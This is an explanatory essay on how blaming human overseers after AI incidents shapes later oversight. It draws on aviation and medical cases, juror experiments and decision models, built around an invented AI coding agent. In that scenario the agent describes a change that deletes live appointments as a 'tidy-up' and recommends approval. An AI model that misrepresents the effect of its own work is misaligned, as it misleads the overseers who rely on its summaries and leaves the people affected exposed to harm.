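# Blaming the operator after an AI incident, and what it does to later human oversight

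## Human oversight, blame and the ways oversight can get worse

Human oversight means that at least one person, the overseer, monitors an automated or AI system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. Pilots and plant operators supervised automation long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. When a system causes harm despite oversight, the overseer is an obvious person to blame. Blame might make the overseer, and colleagues who saw it happen, check more carefully, but it might also make their oversight worse in more than one way.

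### What an overseer does, and needs

In an invented case, a company runs appointment bookings for clinics, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) maintains its code. Joan reviews the agent's changes before they take effect. One Thursday the agent proposes a change to the job that deletes expired bookings. In its summary, the agent calls the change a tidy-up and recommends approval. The change passes its tests, and a separate scanner for risky code raises no warning. Joan, on her thirty-first request of the day, reads the summary, skims the code and approves the change. The new code treats any booking without an end time as expired, and overnight it deletes four thousand live appointments. Some patients miss treatment. On Monday the head of engineering tells a full meeting that the review failed and names Joan as the reviewer.

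An incident is an event like this one, in which a system's behaviour causes harm or disruption. If a colleague had spotted the fault before the job ran, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Joan monitors by reading requests, judges how dangerous each one is, and then accepts it or overrides the agent. An override is a decision to act against a system's recommendation, warning or block. In the paper's framework, a real-time overseer like Joan also has to report the problems she cannot fix to people who watch the system over weeks and can retrain or redesign it. If she stops reporting, those people no longer hear about faults that no single review could fix.

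*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. Joan needs causal power, meaning an available action that would really change the outcome. She also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and how to avert it. The other two conditions are self-control, which includes the ability to keep her attention on the job, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Time is not a separate condition because it affects the others. If Joan has only a few seconds to react, she cannot gather the facts, and she cannot use an override option that expires before she can act. Her motivation affects her intentions, her attention and the effort she puts into staying informed.

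Joan had causal power, since the reject button worked. Her epistemic access is harder to judge, because the faulty line was on her screen among a great deal of other material. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that produce material faster than their users can meaningfully review it, and a stream of approval prompts that leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the paper, experienced developers take an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code which passes its tests is correct. Joan did both. The paper is a position paper, and part of its evidence is developers' own accounts of their work, but unlike most research on oversight, it concerns the kind of system Joan supervises.

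Older research on automation has terms for Joan's mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit code, applies both terms to an AI that relies on a tool. Joan made both errors when she followed the agent's recommendation and missed a fault that the scanner had not flagged. A scanner that gave many irrelevant or false warnings would have created a different risk, alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less to warnings.

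Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this account, an overseer who could not see the problem or could not act on it was not responsible, but an organisation can still blame her. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

### Blame, sanction, accountability and learning

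Everyday speech runs these four together, but one can be present without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) first sets aside a purely causal sense of the word, in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. In this sense, Joan's approval, the agent's code and the gap in the scanner were all causes of the deletions. Blame proper is holding a person at fault for an incident, whether or not a sanction follows. Philosophers disagree about whether its core is a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, a change in how one means to treat the person, or a kind of protest. That dispute probably matters less for Joan's conduct next week than what she took the head of engineering to mean. Even if an investigator writes a strictly causal sentence, Joan may read it as an accusation.

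A sanction is a formal penalty such as discipline, dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution. Joan has had blame and, so far, no sanction.

Accountability is broader than either and can exist before anything goes wrong. A National Academies volume defines it in terms of who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences. Under outcome accountability, people are judged by how things turned out, so Joan failed on Thursday however well she had read the code. Under process accountability, she is judged by how she made the decision, so it matters whether a careful reviewer with thirty other requests would have caught the line. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most real arrangements mix the two, and that laboratory experiments tend to favour process accountability, which makes people search for information more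 thoroughly, among other benefits. But the experimenters typically left it unclear what a good procedure would be, so participants had to think. An organisation with a written checklist encourages people to follow it, even if it is a bad one.

Those experiments also differ from Joan's Monday because the participants knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves or would be paid according to their results, and nobody was blaming them for an incident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and are not under pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Joan is under that pressure, and she can guess what her audience wants to hear. Accountability could still help with her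 next decision, because she has not made it yet, but the conditions look poor.

Blame can get in the way of learning from an incident, which means finding out why it happened and changing something to make it less likely to recur. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) points to hindsight bias. Once people know the outcome, they look for what the operator did wrong and lose sight of what made sense at the time. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe treats operator error as a product of the operator's working environment. On that view, the lesson of Joan's Thursday may be that there were thirty other requests.

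Just culture starts from the premise that an organisation learns only about what people tell it. The policy protects people who report honest errors but still sanctions gross negligence and intentional harm. The psychologist James Reason (1997) gave the idea its standard form in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book on organisational accidents, which are accidents caused by the organisation as well as the person at the controls. Reason thought a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage, deserve severe penalties, and the workforce would see a blanket amnesty as unjust. He wanted people to trust that they could report mistakes, and to know where the line lay between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Drawing that line in a particular case is harder. Just culture was widely adopted in aviation. *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023),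 from the European air traffic body EUROCONTROL, adds that unfair blame reduces reporting and harms people's judgment of everyday risks, though it states this as a principle and gives no measurements.

### Four versions of the following week

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent proposes another change to the same deletion job.

Joan might read the proposed repair, think it is sound, and refuse it anyway. Or she might send it to the database team so that somebody else's name is on the approval, and the clinics wait nine days for the repair. Both are examples of defensive practice, which means choosing what is easiest to justify afterwards over what is best for the case. Defensive practice can also lead overseers to accept outputs. Sterz and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that overseers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand if they think they would have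 no good explanation for overriding it. A count of refusals therefore cannot measure defensive practice. A study has to compare Joan's private opinion of the case with her recorded decision, or compare the decisions people make on the same cases with and without the prospect of defending their choice.

In another version, Joan has stopped trusting her own reading of code, so she waits for the scanner's green mark and approves without opening the file. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when the available evidence shows that it should be questioned. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists people's belief in their own correctness among the factors that shape reliance, so a blow to Joan's confidence could plausibly have this effect. The paper also stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the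 feeling of trust, so a questionnaire about trust will not capture it. Experimenters instead give people wrong advice and count how often they accept it. Some record a first answer before showing the advice and count the switches, because people who agree with the advice may have reached the same conclusion alone. These measures are harder to apply to an agent's work, because a change may be only partly right and the influence builds up over many exchanges. An experimenter could still learn something by planting a known fault in Joan's queue, especially with a record of whether she opened the file.

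In the approval log, a defensive approval and an over-reliant one look the same. The difference is whether Joan saw the fault.

Disengagement means withdrawing attention, effort or willingness to serve from the oversight role. Here Joan approves Tuesday's change in ten seconds, no longer tells the developers when the agent behaves oddly, and asks for a transfer. Reason described learned helplessness, a similar state in whole organisations, in which people conclude that their efforts change nothing and give up. Possible measures of disengagement include time spent per review, the share of files opened, problems passed on and requests to leave the role. Each needs a baseline from before the incident, because people who haven't been blamed also do ten-second reviews when they have approval fatigue.

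The head of engineering was presumably hoping for another outcome, in which Joan opens the file, runs the job on a copy of the data, and finds that it would delete bookings made in another time zone. She refuses the change, then approves the next ten, which are sound. This outcome is plausible, since Sterz and colleagues think that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive and more willing to inform themselves.

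Those ten approvals matter as much as the refusal. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a person tells bad cases from good ones and how readily they raise the alarm. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful changes Joan stops, F is the share of sound changes she stops by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Say that before the incident she stopped 60% of harmful changes and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. If she afterwards stops 80% and 24%, d′ is still about 1.5, so blame has made her readier to refuse but no better at spotting faults. If she stops 80% and 10%, d′ rises to about 2.1 and she is checking better. A manager who counts only the harmful changes stopped will see the same improvement in both cases.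 Being readier to refuse may still be worthwhile if wrongly refused changes do little harm and deleted appointments do a lot.

### Why the question is hard to study

Incidents are rare in any one workplace. Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, to chart how often over-reliance figured in incidents between 2015 and 2025. Such a chart can show a trend in incidents, but a study of blame needs data on the decisions many overseers make in the weeks after an incident. Rarity also makes blame look more effective than it is. Of the thousands of changes Joan has approved, one led to a disaster, so her next week was almost certain to go better than her last, whether or not anyone blamed her.

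Joan has also just watched the agent fail, which may change her behaviour by itself. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier findings that people abandon simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes (algorithm aversion). Other studies found that people favour algorithms over human judgment, and it is unclear how much of either result holds for modern AI. To isolate the effect of blame, a researcher would have to compare Joan with someone who approved the same faulty change but was not blamed. Such pairs are hard to find outside a laboratory because managers do not assign blame at random, and researchers cannot put participants' careers at stake in a laboratory experiment.

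Some reviewers also leave. If Joan gets her transfer and the steadier reviewers stay, the team's record may improve even though no one has learned to check better. A survey of the remaining reviewers would miss Joan, the clearest case of disengagement.

That leaves the organisation's own incident reports, which are plentiful but ambiguous, because reports fall both when a workplace becomes safer and when people start hiding their errors. Thirty reports in a month could come from 40 incidents of which staff reported three in four, or from 150 of which they reported one in five.

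Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals and compared one year's reporting rates with other signs of quality. The rates had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction, and the researchers advise against using them to judge safety. Reporting was higher where staff said that their hospital encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Both correlations are weak, and neither establishes the direction of cause. The survey measured a general impression of punishment, and the study did not involve AI.

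The total number of safety reports can rise while the number of serious ones falls. According to Reason, the rate at which British Airways flight crew filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, under a policy that normally ruled out discipline for reporting. Between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds. This is consistent with honest reporting in an airline that was becoming safer, though there was no comparison airline. A manager watching only the total would have thought the airline was becoming more dangerous. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* describes the same problem in nursing and advises tracking safety indicators that do not depend on staff reports, while *Getting the whole story* proposes linking staff reports with patients' complaints. Joan's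 company could do something similar with complaints from clinics, which will arrive whether or not a reviewer files a report.

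## Who is blamed when a person was supervising the machine

On Monday the head of engineering named Joan, but could also have named whoever decided that one reviewer was enough, whoever let the queue grow past thirty requests a day, or the vendor that sold the agent. Overseers prepare for the blame they expect, so it matters whether their expectations are accurate. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a faulty AI recommendation. One psychiatrist thought the doctor would still be at fault, because the doctor is supposed to be overseeing the system.

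### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names its concept after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest operator takes the blame. Elish thinks this happens because responsibility has not spread along with control. Designers, managers and software all affect what happens in a modern cockpit, yet American aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight.

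Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Another valve, which workers had left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked part of the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full and concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

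Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems and asked for better control-room design, but it also said the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the popular story left out the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

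Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the Airbus's computers dropped their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and his colleague could not feel this through his control stick. At the steepest angles, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again.

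French investigators of the Flight 447 crash listed problems with equipment, training and the crew's response, but American news outlets led with the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed, so the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

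In Elish's third case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the person in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact. The board gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk.

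The criminal case was much narrower, with charges against the driver, Vasquez, but not Uber. In the days after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A year later, according to Fortune (2019), the prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors then charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, where the governor had barred it from continuing.

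At the hearing, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was looking at a messaging program Uber's employees used for work. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job was to watch the road.

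Tempe fits Elish's argument less well than Three Mile Island does. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had working brakes and could watch the road through the windscreen. The board found that she was distracted throughout the trip, so blaming her was reasonable. Elish's crumple zone still describes how much of the blame she took, because investigators found fault with several parties but prosecutors charged only her. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* goes further, saying that the charge against her absolved the failures of the design. That seems too strong, since the board published those failures and Uber lost its Arizona programme. Htin is more persuasive on Vasquez's attention. People who passively monitor a reliable system become worse at noticing anomalies, so a company that assigns one person to do this alone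 should expect lapses.

### When the manufacturer takes the blame

Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error implying that it had not, so the technician gave another. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and the New York Times referred to a computer mistake in a headline.

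Elish offers several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Apart from patients' complaints of pain, the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong. The machine had also plainly failed to work as designed, while the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely had. Only the last reason should help Joan. The agent's code plainly failed, but her company assigned fault within four days, and the bad line was on her screen.

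Flight 447 is now a counterexample too, at least for now. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because nobody had proved that their mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge on appeal said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the prosecution cited poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. The head of the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots.

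The conviction is not final. Airbus says in its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it will take the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and notes that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

Operators do not always end up with the blame, and Elish writes that some automated systems produce no moral crumple zone. She studies public perception, mostly American, and leaves legal liability aside. A handful of famous accidents also can't show how often operators take the blame. Her cases better support the claim that the operator tends to be blamed first, while few facts are known. In France, 17 years passed before a court held the companies responsible, and prosecutors had no surviving crew member to charge. The early blame probably matters more for later oversight, because people keep working before responsibility is settled. Joan has to review a change on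 Tuesday, and other pilots flew for years with the first version of the story.

### Mock jurors and the missed finding

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show what makes people blame an overseer, but an experimenter can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues did this in a 2025 NEJM AI study of 1,334 US adults acting as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

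| What the jurors read about AI | Found fault, brain bleed | Found fault, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the radiologist worked without it | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

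Compared with using no AI, having software that also missed the abnormality did little to reduce blame for the radiologist, and the six-point drop for the brain bleed could easily be chance. When the software found the abnormality, blame rose by about 17 points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. Blame was therefore 23 points higher for the bleed and 15 points higher for the cancer when the AI caught the abnormality than when it missed it.

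Some of that extra blame may be fair, because an alarm is evidence and a careful radiologist looks again at a scan the software has flagged. But how much an alarm counts should depend on how often alarms are false, and jurors didn't know this at first. When the researchers told them that half the alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist at fault fell by 24 percentage points for the bleed but only 6 for the cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it when they hear that it makes errors.

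That explanation fits the false alarms better than the misses. A 1% error rate makes the software sound very good, yet disclosing it still helped the radiologist. Jurors may have reasoned that if such accurate software missed a bleed, it must have been hard to see.

A follow-up by the same group, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's routine affects blame. It had 282 people read about the missed bleed, and in both versions the AI had correctly flagged the scan. One radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. The other read it without AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found the radiologist at fault after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading.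 The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had no AI.

The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so jurors apparently gave radiologists credit for reading independently, even when that reading failed. A hospital could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk by changing the order of their work, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents the finding partly in those terms. The study did not test whether a second reading also protects a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality.

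Both experiments study blame after an AI incident, which is rare in this literature. But the incidents were fictional, and the participants answered online, without hearing rival experts or arguing with other jurors. Joan's judge is her boss, who may know more about software than the participants did and has a department to protect.

### How much choice makes an overseer feel responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers feel when software leaves them less to decide. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one to select. It always left the right action available until the final round, when the researchers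 made every action end in a crash. Everyone then rated how responsible they were.

People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause it. A second action was enough to remove the effect, since the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed the same across the groups, so people with no real choice did not shift their share of responsibility to the developer.

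The single-action group also made the best decisions, while narrowing six actions to two did not significantly improve decisions. In this task, the only restriction that made oversight safer was the one that made the overseer feel less responsible. Participants could still reject the single action, but people in all the groups rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think the option to reject was a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone.

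The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and nobody accused them of anything. The researchers did not ask outsiders whether they would excuse an overseer who had only one button to press. If they would not, she would be blamed for a decision that never felt like hers. Joan's reject button works, so she probably feels responsible already.

### Contradicting a machine that was right, or following one that was wrong

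Baird thinks radiologists risk more blame for wrongly contradicting AI than for wrongly agreeing with it. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. His own experiments support only part of this, because every radiologist in them missed an abnormality. None believed a false alarm and gave a healthy patient a harmful treatment. In the versions where the software also missed the abnormality, the radiologist agreed with it but had not necessarily followed it.

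Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested both mistakes. They recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, having excluded the rest mainly for failing comprehension checks. Each person read about a physician treating ovarian cancer whose AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm, so the physician had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

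In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment, mostly in 2023, with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts often use lay juries. The table shows the general public's average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame.

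| What the physician did | Tobia and colleagues, US | Tacconelli and colleagues, US | Tacconelli and colleagues, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, gave the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Followed wrong advice, gave the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Rejected right advice, gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Rejected right advice, gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

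In the first experiment, the AI's support for a physician's dose added 1.22 points whether the dose was standard or unusual, while giving the standard dose added only 0.68. In the American repeat, the AI's support added 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed in the three years between the two experiments, or the samples may have differed. In the German public's ratings, the AI's support added 0.30 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the unusual one. In the German physicians' ratings, it added the most for the unusual dose, about three-quarters of a point.

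A physician at work faces a different comparison, because the AI has already made its recommendation and the physician can only accept or reject it. If the AI recommends the standard dose, accepting is clearly safer, by 0.71 points in the American repeat. If it recommends the unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting are statistically equivalent in all three of the newer samples. So physicians are judged more harshly for contradicting a machine that was right than for following one that was wrong, but mainly when the machine recommends what most colleagues would have done.

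An experiment with real money supports the same conclusion. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 US adults could spend their own points to punish them, and each point spent took three from the target. People who kept everything without any advice lost 16 points on average, compared with 13 for those who had followed selfish advice and 18 for those who had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

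Following bad advice thus reduced the punishment by only about a fifth. Evaluators also punished people slightly more for giving to charity after a human had advised them to be selfish, so some evaluators seem to have disliked defiance itself. The reduction may differ for overseers, though, because the people who followed bad advice had made a selfish choice, while an overseer who approves a bad change has usually made an honest mistake.

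Outside the laboratory, an overseer who follows a faulty system is often blamed no less for it. American courts have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice, according to Leib and colleagues. Vasquez was convicted for failing to correct her car's mistake, and in 2022 California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. The operators at Three Mile Island made the opposite mistake when they switched off a safety system that was working correctly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The review warns that clinicians may be liable whether they follow the AI or override it.

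These cases do not show that following is the riskier choice, because people accept a system's output far more often than they reject it, and so most incidents will involve somebody who went along with it. The cases do differ from the dosage experiments, in which the physician who accepted the wrong dose had no obvious sign that it was wrong. A lawyer can look up a citation, and a driver can look at the road. This suggests that people may forgive an overseer for trusting a machine after a proper check but blame her heavily for trusting it instead of checking. Jurors gave credit for a second reading, which fits this idea, but none of these experiments compared an overseer who checked and agreed with one who agreed without checking.

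In principle, a formula from negligence law separates these cases. As Htin explains, American courts often call a person negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Looking up a citation takes almost no effort, so B is tiny and a lawyer who doesn't do it is negligent. If a hospital uses an AI because it detects patterns that no human can see, B is close to infinite for the doctor who has to verify them.

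Joan falls somewhere between the lawyer and the doctor. Suppose a close reading of one change costs $40 of her time, and one change in 5,000 contains a fault that would do $100,000 of damage and that only a close reading would catch. The expected loss from skimming is $20 per change, less than the $40 a close reading costs, so skimming would not be negligent. Htin worries that courts rarely have such numbers for AI and fall back on hindsight. Everybody at Monday's meeting had the benefit of hindsight, since they already knew which of the 5,000 changes was faulty.

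## How expected blame changes the decision to accept, override or pass on

On Tuesday Joan has another change to review, and she remembers Monday's meeting. She doesn't know whether the agent is right. She can only weigh how likely it is to be wrong against the consequences she would face for each possible mistake, and the meeting has changed those consequences.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability, in Joan's judgment, that the AI is wrong. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong output and O the cost of overriding a right one. Accepting only hurts if the AI is wrong, so its expected cost is p × A. Overriding only hurts if the AI is right, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × O. Joan should override when pA is greater than (1 − p)O, which rearranges to:

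p > O / (A + O)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a wrong acceptance does 90 units of harm and a wrong override does 10, and Joan cares about these harms as much as the clinics do. The threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, so she should refuse any change she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being faulty.

Now suppose the company punishes wrong overrides, and Joan counts the penalty as 80. This raises O to 90 and the threshold to 50%. She will approve a change she thinks has a 40% chance of deleting appointments, which is over-reliance, even though she reads code as well as before. An overseer might reasonably expect such a penalty, since participants in the drug-dosage experiments judged physicians more harshly for rejecting correct, standard advice.

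If the company instead sets a penalty of 400 for wrong acceptances, A becomes 490 and the threshold falls to 2%. Joan will refuse a change that she is 95% sure is sound. This is defensive overriding, and the head of engineering encouraged it at Monday's meeting by blaming her for an approval.

### The same skill, a different criterion

In signal detection terms, both penalties leave Joan's skill, d′, unchanged and move only her response criterion, β. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, β is a threshold on a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is how many times more likely Joan would be to see this evidence if the change were faulty than if it were sound. The best criterion depends on the payoffs of the four possible outcomes and on how common faults are. If correct decisions cost nothing and r is the share of changes that are faulty,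 it is:

β = (1 − r)/r × O/A

This is the same rule as before, except that r describes what Joan knows before she opens the file, while p is her estimate afterwards.

Suppose one change in 50 is faulty and Joan's d′ is 1.5, about the same as in the earlier example. The table shows what she would do under each penalty. The last column includes only the original harms of 90 and 10, not the penalties to Joan.

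| Penalty Joan expects | Threshold for p | β | Faulty changes stopped | Sound changes refused | Harm per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.4 | 35% | 3% | about 1,460 |
| 80 for a wrong override | 50% | 49 | 3% | 0.04% | about 1,750 |
| 400 for a wrong acceptance | 2% | 1 | 77% | 23% | about 2,630 |

Approving everything unread would do 1,800 units of harm. The penalty for wrong acceptances therefore leaves the company worse off than having no reviewer, even though it more than doubles the share of faults Joan stops. The penalty would be right if a wrong acceptance really did 490 units of harm, because a threshold of 2% would then be correct.

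Relying on the machine to some extent is also correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that a person with a warning system should use two criteria for deciding there is a problem, a looser one when the system has raised an alarm and a stricter one when it hasn't. If the scanner raises no alarm and that halves the chance of a fault to one in 100, Joan's best β without penalties rises from 5.4 to 11.

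A change in how readily an overseer accepts an AI's advice does not always make her decisions worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from an AI and finds that a neutral attitude is best when the two are about equally accurate. Readiness to accept helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is more accurate. An overseer who trusted a poor system too much might therefore make better decisions if being blamed made her less ready to accept its advice. She would still have to examine its output more closely to get better at spotting faults.

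### Passing the case on, or checking it

Suppose blame multiplies both original costs by five, so that A is 450 and O is 50. The threshold is still 10%, because it depends only on the ratio between the costs. But the expected cost of accepting or overriding while equally unsure is now five times as high.

Joan can also pass the change to the database team, which costs her 12. With the original costs this is never worthwhile, because the better of accepting and overriding has an expected cost of at most 9, reached when p is exactly 10%. With the higher costs, that maximum rises to 45. Passing the change on now beats accepting when 450p is more than 12, and beats overriding when 50(1 − p) is more than 12, so it is her best choice whenever p lies between about 2.7% and 76%. A company could therefore blame both mistakes evenhandedly, leave its reviewers no more inclined to accept or override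 than before, and still have most of the doubtful cases passed to another team.

Instead of passing the job to the database team, Joan could test it on a copy of the data. The test reveals the truth, and its time and effort count as a loss of 12 for her. The arithmetic is the same as for passing the job on, so she should run the test whenever p is between 2.7% and 76%. The deterrence case for blame is that an overseer who feels only a small part of the harm from her mistakes will skip checks that are worth making, and blame can give her a reason to make them.

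For this to work, the overseer must be able to check, and checking must be less of a burden to them than avoiding the decision. At Joan's company, the reverse may be true. Testing the job takes her afternoon, while forwarding it takes her a minute and leaves the clinics with the nine-day delay. If the burden on her is 2 for forwarding and 12 for testing, more blame will lead her to forward more jobs.

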